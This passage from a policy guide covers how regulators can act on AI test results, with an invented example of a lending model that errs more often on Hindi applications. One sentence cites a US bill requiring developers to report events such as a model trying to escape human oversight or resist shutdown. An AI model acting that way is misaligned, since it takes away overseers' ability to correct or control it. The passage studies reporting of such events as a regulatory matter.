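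A regulator can use a **licence condition** to impose a test on the private firms it licenses. For example, it could require every bank to run the test before using a model and again after each major update.

An **incident report** informs the regulator but does not itself require the company to fix the problem. The law can link reporting to repair by making a failed test a reportable event and requiring the company to say what it will do about it. In the United States, a bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) would give developers of certain models seven days to report events such as a model trying to escape human oversight or resist shutdown. Many of these events could first appear in a test. The British government is considering how to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against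 growing AI risks* (2026).

A **regulator's order** is the most direct route. It requires one company to do one thing by a certain date, and the company can appeal. Smith describes an October 2026 amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and impose sanctions. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which seems to describe the same amendment, presents it more mildly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Much will depend on the secondary legislation that is supposed to follow.

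### A worked example: the lender and the Hindi applications

In an invented example, an Indian lender uses a foreign company's model to screen loan applications. The model passes some to a loan officer and rejects the rest. Testers prepare 2,000 applications in English and 2,000 in Hindi, and experienced loan officers agree on the right decision for each. The model gets 80 of the English applications wrong (4 percent) and 220 of the Hindi ones (11 percent).

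To learn whether the gap of 7 percentage points could be chance, the testers calculate its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the test with new applications:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0083, or about 0.8 percentage points.

The gap is more than eight times its standard error. If the model were equally accurate in both languages, a gap this large would occur by chance far less than once in a billion tests. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 5.4 to 8.6 points. The formula assumes the two sets of applications are unrelated. If the Hindi applications are translations of the English ones, the standard error depends on how many applications the model gets wrong in both languages, but it is at most about 0.85 points.

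The calculation rules out chance, but the test itself may be flawed. Unnatural Hindi might confuse the model in ways that real applications would not, so native speakers should read the test cases it got wrong. They should also count how many were wrongful rejections, which hurt applicants, and how many were wrongful approvals, which can leave people with debts they can't repay. If the lender screens 100,000 Hindi applications a year and they resemble the test, the model will get about 11,000 wrong, 7,000 more than at the English rate.

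The lender can limit the harm at once by sending all Hindi applications to its staff. Only the developer can retrain the original model.

If the country has **an institute alone**, the institute tells the lender and the developer what it found and may publish the result, but nobody can order a fix. A responsible lender will switch to human screening, but another may decide that the extra staff cost too much. That lender could also dispute the finding, since the institute may have had to test the model through an ordinary account, without the lender's own instructions and settings. The developer may offer a fix in a later version. Its contract may also leave the lender liable for mistakes, a practice the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises because deployers are often less powerful and less able to prevent the harm. Rejected applicants may never hear about the test.

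With **an institute beside the banking regulator**, the regulator also gets the report. It can require the lender to hand over its settings so the institute can repeat the test on the real system. If the gap remains, the regulator can order human screening for Hindi applications and a review of past rejections. It cannot order the foreign developer to retrain the model, but the lender has a strong reason to press for a repair or find another supplier. This arrangement can still fail if the regulator does not read the report, treats language bias as someone else's job or has no authority over the lender, which might be an unlicensed loan app. Under the middle design, the regulator would at least have to give its reasons by the deadline.

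If the institute is **inside an AI regulator**, the testers tell their colleagues in enforcement, who can demand records from both companies and order both to act. But a cautious developer might have given the testers less help in the first place, and it might ignore the order if it has no office in the country. The lender could receive conflicting instructions from the AI regulator and the banking regulator. Officials who know AI but not lending might order the lender to stop using the model for Hindi applications immediately, without checking that it had enough staff to read them. That would create a different unfairness, because Hindi speakers would wait longer for loans than English speakers.

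### Which design suits which country?

If a country has few AI experts but strong sector regulators, a small institute beside them is the better choice. The banking regulator already knows the lender, can inspect it and understands how an order would affect borrowers. It mainly lacks a good test, which the institute can supply to the health and telecoms regulators as well. Each regulator should name an official to receive the findings. If the regulators are capable but slow, or companies refuse to let the testers in, the middle design is worth requesting from parliament.

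In a country with few experts and weak sector regulators, an institute that sits beside those regulators would mostly write reports that nobody uses. An AI regulator that does its own testing and has the power to act on the results would not have to hand them to another body, but it would compete with the existing regulators for the same money and staff. It suits such a country only if the government can fund it for years, protect its head from dismissal and limit it at first to a few important uses, such as credit, health and welfare.

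A cheaper option is to put the testers inside the country's strongest existing regulator, perhaps the central bank or the data protection authority, and let other regulators borrow them. The host would put its own field first, so the sharing agreement should reserve some of the testers' time for hospitals and welfare offices. If no regulator is strong enough to host them, the government can begin by setting conditions on what it buys, which requires a competent buyer and a good contract. These conditions would protect people who use public services, but not the customers of a private lender.
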